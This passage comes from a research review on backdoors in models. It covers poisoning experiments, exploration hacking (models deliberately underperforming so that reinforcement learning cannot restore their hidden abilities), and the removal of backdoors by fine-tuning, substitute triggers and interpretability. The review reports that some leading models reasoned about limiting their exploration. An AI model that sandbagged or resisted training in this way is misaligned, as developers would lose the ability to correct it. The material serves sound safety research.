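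The effect also appears outside language models. A small network was trained on 500 digits with a white patch in the corner, all mislabelled as 7. When the patch was added to digits the network had never seen with one, it misread 9.8 per cent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits of the same kinds as the mislabelled ones raised this to 60.5 per cent. Adding the same number of other kinds of digits instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent.

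In a test closer to safety training, Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming its instructions, each with a prompt that openly asked for this. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean and had a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7 per cent. These are the highest rates reached during each run, so they somewhat overstate the typical rate.

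Most earlier studies found that clean data weakened a backdoor or made little difference. The new experiments cover only small models, but they show that diluting poisoned data with clean data is not a reliable fix. Clean data that closely resemble the poisoned examples can provide the contrast that a backdoor depends on.

### When the model's actions choose the data

In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions largely determine which examples it sees, whereas in supervised training developers choose them. A model trained by reinforcement learning may therefore never produce the behaviour that a reward would strengthen. *Gradient hacking* points out that a model could avoid actions that it knows would earn a high reward, and training would not reinforce them until random exploration found them, which could take a very long time.

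A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If all the attempts receive the same reward, the comparison provides no gradient. With N attempts and a probability p of success in each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For eight attempts, this is 57 per cent if p is 0.1, but only 0.8 per cent if p is 0.001.

Developers can increase exploration by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely choices more common. Suppose a model chooses between two actions and gives the better one a score (logit) 10 points lower than the other. At a temperature of 1, it picks the better action in about one attempt in 22,000. At a temperature of 2, it does so in about one in 150, so about 5 per cent of groups of eight attempts include the better action, and the reward can reinforce it in those groups.

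Randomness helps more here than in the example with w and t, because it can put the missing behaviour into the training data. But it works poorly when success requires a long sequence of such choices. If five are needed in a row, sampling even at the higher temperature produces them only about once in 74 billion attempts.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tested this by building models that deliberately did badly on certain tasks, then rewarding good performance to see whether reinforcement learning would bring the hidden ability back. Models that were only told to underperform usually recovered. So did models trained only a little to underperform, but some that were trained more showed almost no improvement. Variation in the wrong answers also mattered. On one set of four-option questions, a model whose wrong answers varied rose from 25 per cent correct to over 50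 per cent, while one that followed a fixed rule did not improve.

Supervised fine-tuning on good answers avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the model tries. On coding tasks, it restored the hidden ability within about 100 steps, even in a model that had resisted reinforcement learning. On another set of questions, ten steps were enough. Jang and colleagues call this result encouraging but expected, since narrow fine-tuning had created the resistance. However, developers may not have good answers to train on. Redwood Research adds that fine-tuning on human demonstrations could underestimate a model's ability, because the model might do better with its own strategies.

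Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the weights that fine-tuning had changed. Moderate noise briefly improved performance on the coding tasks where the model was holding back, while performance on the others steadily declined. With more noise, both collapsed. The resistance was apparently more fragile than the ability it concealed, which makes noise useful for detecting the resistance, but adding noise could not remove it without also damaging the ability.

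None of these models had learned to resist by themselves. In the comments on *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, one participant said that resisting training through exploration was clearly possible in principle. Another had once tried to get a model to do it and reported that it "didn't work very well". The second comment gives no details, so it is weak evidence, but it fits what Jang and colleagues found in leading models that had no such training. Given enough information about their situation, these models sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration, but they mostly lacked the tendency to act on that reasoning.

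Another worry in the same discussion is that reinforcement learning could leave behind a behaviour that later supervised training can't remove. One commenter thought removing such a backdoor might require knowing its trigger, which would be somewhere in the training logs but perhaps impossible to find.

### What supplies a direction

The most direct remedy is to include the trigger in the training data, with the desired answer. In the example with w and t, this turns a gradient of zero into one that steadily reduces w. Jang and colleagues did something similar on the questions where ten steps were enough. Half of their fine-tuning examples contained the cue that made the model underperform.

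Developers who don't know a backdoor's trigger may be able to remove the backdoor by training against a substitute trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a language model that used tools. Then, acting as defenders who knew nothing about it, they planted a second backdoor with their own trigger and trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. After they trained the model against the second trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

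Similar triggers interfered with each other most. When both were place names, for example, the original backdoor never survived intact, although its trigger sometimes set off the second backdoor's action instead. This suggests that the two backdoors shared some of their weights, so a gradient that weakened one also weakened the other.

Backdoors planted together in groups of two to four were harder to overwrite. Planting another backdoor erased only about 36 per cent of them, and Huang and colleagues suspect that they reinforced one another. Even so, training directly against one member of a group also disabled 52 of 60 others. The method does not necessarily erase everything, since the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one model that had returned to normal answers.

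Intervening on the circuit directly would not require a gradient. Setting w to zero removes the backdoor at once, whatever the training data contain, but researchers must first find the right weight. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several kinds of sparse autoencoder for detecting backdoors from differences in internal activity. Success on such tests may not carry over to behaviours that arise by accident. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly on how they trained it in.

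If the circuit has backups, researchers would have to remove those too. To confirm they had found them all, they would still need an input that used to trigger the behaviour.
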